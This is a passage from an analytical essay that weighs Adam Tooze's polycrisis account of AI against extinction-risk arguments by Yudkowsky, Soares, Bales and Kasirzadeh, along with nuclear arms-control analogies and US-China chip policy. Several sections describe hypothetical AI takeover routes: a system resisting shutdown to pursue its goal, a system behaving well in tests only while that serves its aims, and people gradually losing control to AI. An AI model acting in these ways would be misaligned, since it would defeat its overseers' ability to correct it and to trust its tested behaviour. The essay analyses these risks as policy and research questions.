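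Finance may not be what keeps the race going. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it had become clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. Hardly anyone followed him, and the work continued after Germany surrendered. In 1949 a committee under Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered its development a few months later. Investors had little to lose from stopping on either occasion, yet the government went ahead. Tallarita finds the scientists' reasons "eerily similar" to those AI developers give today, and concludes that people will almost certainly build superintelligent AI if they can. The money at stake in AI adds to obstacles that were already enough to prevent a halt in the 1940s.

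Private finance can also constrain AI development. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and concludes that the only constraints on them are financial and physical. Ferguson, Tooze's old opponent from Davos, thus gives investors a role that Tooze mostly overlooks here. If lenders lost confidence, AI development could slow without any politician deciding that it should, which could not have happened to the Manhattan Project. But lenders would cut whatever looked unprofitable, which might not be the most dangerous work.

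### Arms control when companies own the technology

People who want international rules for AI often start from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Tooze's argument about ownership could be read as ruling out these models, because Washington and Moscow owned the missiles they agreed to limit. A government that signed an AI treaty would also have to make powerful companies obey it, over their shareholders' objections.

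Yet the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects privately owned civil reactors and fuel plants, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical works. The state takes on the treaty obligation and then binds its companies by law. Private ownership gives more people a reason to resist a treaty and the means to lobby against it, but it does not make the precedent useless.

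A more serious difficulty is that a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. This would be true even if the government nationalised every AI laboratory. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Inspectors could also count the closest equivalents in AI, advanced chips and data centres, but this would not account for copied models. Gibbons quotes two experts who see "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing a powerful general capability to the public.

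Gibbons finds the comparison more useful on the concentration of power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic individually decide to release models that could harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, through other people's misuse. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find most Americans uneasy about leaving the decision to one person. The president's sole authority complicates Tooze's contrast between state and private control, because the state programme he describes with some nostalgia produced the purest case of what he calls hyper-agency, a single person with the power to kill millions within half an hour.

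### A cold war with China?

In 2022 Tooze wrote in the Financial Times of a new cold war between China and the United States, but almost immediately called the phrase "an inadequate short-hand" in Chartbook. In that post, he argued that the leaders of Russia, China and the United States were all acting as if their countries' identities were at stake. Each government saw its own moves as defensive, but a government defending something so fundamental will escalate. He thought the situation was worse than the original Cold War because nobody felt that time was on their side.

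His later descriptions are calmer. In a passage from July 2023 that Spectre quotes, he wrote that neither side was trying to defeat the other outright and that the conflict had "no obvious landing place". In December 2025 he titled a post *The old new Cold War is dead*, and in April 2026 he explained in another post why twenty-first-century America is not like Edwardian Britain, a comparison people often use to predict war with a rising China.

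Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says it is far from clear that coming second in nuclear weapons made much difference during the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States and still became a superpower. Coming second would have mattered much more in the Second World War. Roggeveen therefore thinks that whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a more important weapon than the bomb, and on which of the two conflicts the present resembles. Tooze's point about identity suggests that governments that believe they are fighting for survival may race as if they were in the Second World War, even when second place would be safe.

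Tooze gives China only a small part in *Malign coincidence*, suggesting that an "opaque threat from China" perhaps adds to the hurry of American firms. His example is the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia lost almost $600bn of its market value in a day. The hyperscalers then increased their spending, which is consistent with Tooze's suggestion but also with their being mainly afraid of one another. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge favours the second explanation. It attributes the race to a handful of companies fighting for market share, and calls it misleading to project that fight onto nations. It considers talk of an arms race actively harmful for countries other than the United States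 and China, because such talk makes AI policy seem a matter of choosing a side.

Tooze contrasts China and the United States more sharply in *Alien v. Predator*. China is unprecedented in size and speed, but he recognises its programme as a "super-sized version" of the great developmental states of the twentieth century. The United States, in his account, has no single programme, and its elites have lost their coherence. He compares the country to a petri dish from which strange things emerge, above all AI.

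That fits solar panels and shipyards better than it fits AI. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and several of China's other leading developers are commercial internet companies, much like their American rivals. Tooze also objects to analogies because they make the present look familiar, so it is odd that he finds China familiar by comparing it with the Soviet Union and mid-century America.

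American policy on chips further supports his view of Washington. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China and persuaded allies to join in, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called export controls "a new strategic asset". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the controls with CoCom, the committee through which Western governments kept technology from the Soviet bloc, and warns that a difficult task has become harder. But Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to do more with less computing power.

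The Trump administration then rescinded Biden's rules but blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with them. It dropped the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person (Phenomenal World, 2025). Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. In *Top Links 1297 Nvidia shambles* (November 2026), Tooze marvelled at news that Trump and Vance had persuaded Nvidia's board that Huang was not a security risk: "It was that way around!" Truman probably would not have reassured DuPont's directors in this way.

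Beijing has been more methodical. It keeps an official catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and in August 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including personalised recommendation. Washington was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change gave Beijing a say over any sale of the app's recommendation algorithm. The catalogue fits Tooze's picture of a familiar kind of state, but Beijing would hardly need to restrict AI exports if Chinese companies simply carried out a state plan. During the Cold War, CoCom's controls worked in one direction because the West held most of the technology worth withholding, whereas China now has AI of its own that it wants to keep from others.

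## Polycrisis and extinction risk compared

Tooze's comparisons with the bomb and with China are mostly about who owns and controls AI. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction think ownership matters much less, because they expect a sufficiently capable system to escape its builder's control.

### The argument for extinction

The best-known recent version of the argument is in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed it in a September podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The argument has four steps.

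The first is that companies will succeed in building AI that is more capable than people at almost everything, including planning, persuasion and scientific research. This is easier to believe now that the best public models can complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

The second step is that training does not reliably control what such a system will try to do. Soares discusses this in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast episode on what it means for AI to be "grown" rather than "crafted". Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people invented contraception.

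The third step is loss of control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains the two theses that usually support it. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In the standard example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop people from turning it off.

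The last step in the argument is that a system that can outplan everyone would win the conflict, and people's loss would be permanent.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so a critic needs to refute only one. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) mentions several reasons for doubt. AI may be less inclined to seek power than the argument requires, or less capable of seizing it, and people may avoid building such systems or use other AI tools to resist them. The parallel with evolution is also loose, because developers can test a system and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a capable enough system could behave well in tests for as long as doing so served its goals.

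They are close to certain that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, is much less certain but still alarmed. CBS News (2026) reported that in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Hubinger put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (2026) adds that this was a personal estimate for the next ten years. Hubinger considers present models low-risk but worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI until the result is superintelligent.

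Press accounts differ on whether the 10% estimate applies only without proper safeguards. Maxwell (2026) includes that condition in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, but TMTPost does not. If the condition is correct and the chance of ending up without safeguards is one half, the overall risk is about 5%. Other researchers avoid numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's future co-founder Dario Amodei, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

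### Where Tooze differs

Tooze does not dismiss the danger. In October 2026 he wrote of "world-threatening technologies" fueled by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". (The hyperscalers' own bonds are mostly investment grade, so "junk" fits only the weaker borrowers around them.) Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger to the gap between what training rewards and what a system ends up pursuing, while Tooze attributes it to the people and money behind the system. The two explanations are compatible, since the first concerns why a superintelligence might be lethal and the second why people would build it anyway.

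They also rely on different evidence. Tooze uses investment, bond sales, share prices and the conduct of executives and politicians. Readers can check most of this evidence, but they can learn little from it about how a superintelligence would behave. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to reason about its behavior from how training works and from weaker systems.

Tooze gives no probability. On the panel in Beijing, he said that AI might or might not utterly transform the world: "We don't know." That is honest, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs at least a very rough estimate of the odds. With eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a chance a hundred times smaller still means eight million. Someone who rejects Hubinger's figure as far too high may therefore still have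 reason to want strong precautions.

Soares and Tooze differ most in their remedies. Soares wants the United States, China and other countries to jointly stop anyone from building superintelligence. Tooze proposes no programme in his writing on AI, but his complaints about private ownership point towards public control, with officials deciding how fast to develop AI. Public control could remove the pressure to compete for investors, but a government laboratory using the same training methods would still not know what goals its system had acquired.

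### Suspicion of the companies' warnings

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of existential risk and asked for controls on the pace of development. In his Financial Times column, Tooze writes that this immediately made people suspect them of promoting their own business by spreading alarm to get regulations that would protect a fragile monopoly. He mentions the suspicion as an effect of the industry's conflicts of interest and doesn't say whether he shares it.

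The suspicion has a sound economic basis. If a safety rule costs every developer $100m a year, that is 0.1 per cent of sales for a company that sells $100bn and 20 per cent for one that sells $500m. The larger company could welcome the rule because it would drive the smaller one out of the market. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, a profile of the AI safety researcher David Krueger, raises the same concern that heavy regulation lets the best-connected firms concentrate power.

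But the ban on superintelligence that Soares wants would take away the product that the leading companies hope to sell, so self-interest explains calls for licensing much better than it explains his position. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Hubinger still works there, but it was poor advertising for the company when he said publicly that it had not solved the problem of aligning a superintelligence, meaning giving it goals that people would endorse, and was not clearly on the way to doing so. A warning can also be true even if the people giving it profit from it, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm manufacturers benefit from the fear of it.

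There is also a cynical explanation for building the technology, which is the desire for power. In another episode of Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that anyone who could control a superintelligence would become enormously powerful. He doubts that control is possible, and treats the concentration of power as a separate worry from extinction. Concentration of power is closer to Tooze's concern, because his complaint about hyper-agency is already about how much a few people can do.

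### Two directions of causation

The claim that AI makes other crises worse is easy to confuse with the claim that other crises weaken the restraints on AI. Tooze's texts contain some support for both, though not equally.

| Text | AI worsens other crises | Other crises weaken restraints on AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Malign coincidence* (September 2025) | The boom keeps business leaders complacent while Trump's movement dismantles institutions | Trump's Washington stays out of the hyperscalers' way, and fear of China may add to their hurry |
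| *Alien v. Predator* (July 2026) | Investors are betting on a shock to work far larger than the one from Chinese competition | American elites have lost coherence, and hardly anyone in Washington tries to guide AI |
| The Financial Times column and *Against historic normalization* (October 2026) | AI threatens the world, but Tooze does not trace its effects on other crises | Dependence on Wall Street makes AI costly to stop |

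The evidence for the first claim is uneven. Tooze can point to the silence of executives in 2025, although that silence has other possible explanations. The shock to work has so far only been promised to investors, as he says himself.

The October texts only partly support the second claim. The fear of a stock market crash protects AI companies, but their own boom created that fear, so this is a case of AI weakening the restraints on itself. *Malign coincidence* is better evidence, since the crisis of American government began before the AI boom and, in Tooze's account, the companies took advantage of it. Rivalry with China is another outside force. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes how talk of an arms race makes any restraint on the companies look unpatriotic.

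Together, the two claims mean that the boom shields the administration, which in turn leaves the companies alone. The connection is loose, since Tooze regards the alliance as a coincidence.

The direction of causation matters for policy. If AI mainly worsens other crises, slowing it down should ease them. If other crises mainly weaken the restraints on AI, a trade truce with China or a functioning Congress could do as much for AI safety as a technical advance.

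### AI as the main source of the polycrisis

George Soros was early in linking AI to the polycrisis. In *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?*, Soros (2023) ranks AI first among the causes, followed by climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Tooze was attracted to the word partly because it named no challenge as dominant. Soros's ranking gives up this feature, though it still allows for several causes.

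Soros barely argued for the ranking. He was impressed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He also believed that AI helps "closed societies", in which individuals serve the rulers, because it is so good at surveillance. But he did not show that AI had worsened the climate or the war. He explained best how the conflict between open and closed societies affects AI. Rules for AI would have to apply worldwide, since anyone who evaded them would gain an advantage, and he thought the conflict made such rules unattainable. He thus clearly stated the second claim three years before Tooze's column.

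Soros also expected AI disinformation to play a dangerous part in the 2024 American election. Bales reviewed the research early in 2025 and judged that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

### How an AI polycrisis could become permanent

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, supplies the argument that Soros left out. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. He begins by assuming that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to follow, and that nobody builds an AI with insatiable goals, such as a paperclip maximiser.

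The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth. Tooze tried to trace the links between every pair of crises in his crisis matrix, but Bales looks for a general mechanism. He argues that harms can leave society less able to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so they have less reason to fix them. They resemble Tooze's complacent executives, except that in his account the boom distracts the executives. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

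Bales sees three routes from there to catastrophe. In one, a small group could gain extreme power and keep it. In another, people could gradually hand decisions to AI because any company or country that refused would lose to those that did not. The systems might then pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as GDP, at the expense of human wellbeing. On either of these routes, people could survive but permanently lose their long-term prospects. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a danger similar to the first, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. This is close to Tooze's worry about labour's falling share of income.

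The third route is the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Bales thinks it more plausible in a society already in polycrisis, because AI systems would hold more power from the outset and people would be slower to notice and resist. To take invented numbers, suppose that the chance of a takeover is 5 per cent in a society that works normally and 20 per cent in a polycrisis, and that the chance of a polycrisis is 30 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20, or 9.5 per cent. Preventing the polycrisis would cut it by nearly half, to 5 per cent.

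An important difference between Bales's polycrisis and Tooze's is that AI causes all the harms in Bales's, so they have a single source even though they arise through many mechanisms.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes decisive from accumulative AI risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, typically caused by one superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

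Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and deepfakes and surveillance have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

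Whether the damage from disruptions accumulates depends on how fast people repair it. Suppose a society has 100 units of capacity, each disruption destroys 10, and before the next one people restore a fixed share of whatever is missing. If they restore half, the loss never exceeds 20 units. If they restore only 5 per cent, the fourteenth disruption destroys the last of the capacity. The disruptions are the same in both cases, so a list of AI's harms, however long, is not enough to establish that they will add up to a collapse.

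Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid's spread from one region into a global emergency. Covid shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is weaker evidence of irreversible collapse, because most economies recovered and the same connections helped to distribute vaccines.

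The distinction is useful because the two kinds of risk call for different institutions. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for systemic risk. Tooze's skills suit monitoring accumulative risk, because he already follows how trouble in bonds, energy and politics spreads. They would give little warning of a single AI system that behaved well only while it had to.

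### What each side misses

A misaligned superintelligence would be just as dangerous if taxpayers had paid for it. If polycrisis implies that no single cause can explain a catastrophe, it rules out by definition that such a system could cause one by itself. A defender of Tooze can answer that he has no such rule. In July 2026 he described the world as "Not one nightmare" but several overlapping ones, which is an observation about the present and could stop being true. This answer avoids a contradiction, but Tooze's writing on AI doesn't assess whether training can control a system's goals, so he cannot say whether AI, which he calls a world-threatening nightmare, would be fatal by itself.

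The objection from Tooze's side is that a technical account cannot explain why people ignore it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) recalls that more than 30,000 people signed a letter demanding a pause in AI development, and that the public then moved on and began using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Coxon's resignation brought extinction back into the news six months later, but a lack of attention had not been the original problem.

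Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply. Unlike winning a race to the atomic bomb, which gives a country a weapon, winning a race to a misaligned superintelligence kills that country along with everyone else. Leaders who understood this would want to stop out of self-interest, whatever their investors said.

The reply works only if the leaders are nearly certain they would die. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure may see a 10 per cent chance of death and a 90 per cent chance of other outcomes, perhaps including dominance. If rivals seem likely to build the technology anyway, stopping alone gives up the chance of dominance and removes little of the danger. At that level of risk, the race can continue even among people who believe the warnings, and the question of who profits from it becomes central again.

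### Arguments without observed cases

No one has observed AI causing human extinction, and no one would survive to report it. Bales compares his method to that of NASA, which considers how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. This method can show that a path to disaster is coherent and plausible enough to investigate, but not how likely it is, and Bales does not claim otherwise. Unlike Bales, NASA's engineers can also test components and study earlier failures.

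Waiting to see whether humanity survives would do very little to settle a disagreement about extinction risk. Suppose one person puts the risk over ten years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. The first therefore gives survival a probability of 90 per cent and the second 99 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, an observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would now give the first a 48 per cent chance, down from 50.

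Researchers can learn more from the separate steps. They can test whether AI systems resist correction or pursue goals their developers did not intend. Coxon cited a recent attack by AI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, as a warning that should push the laboratories to coordinate. For the gradual route, economists can measure whether job losses reduce trust in government and how quickly that trust returns. A negative result would count against a particular step, but a positive one would leave open whether the same behaviour persists in systems far more capable than any tested so far.
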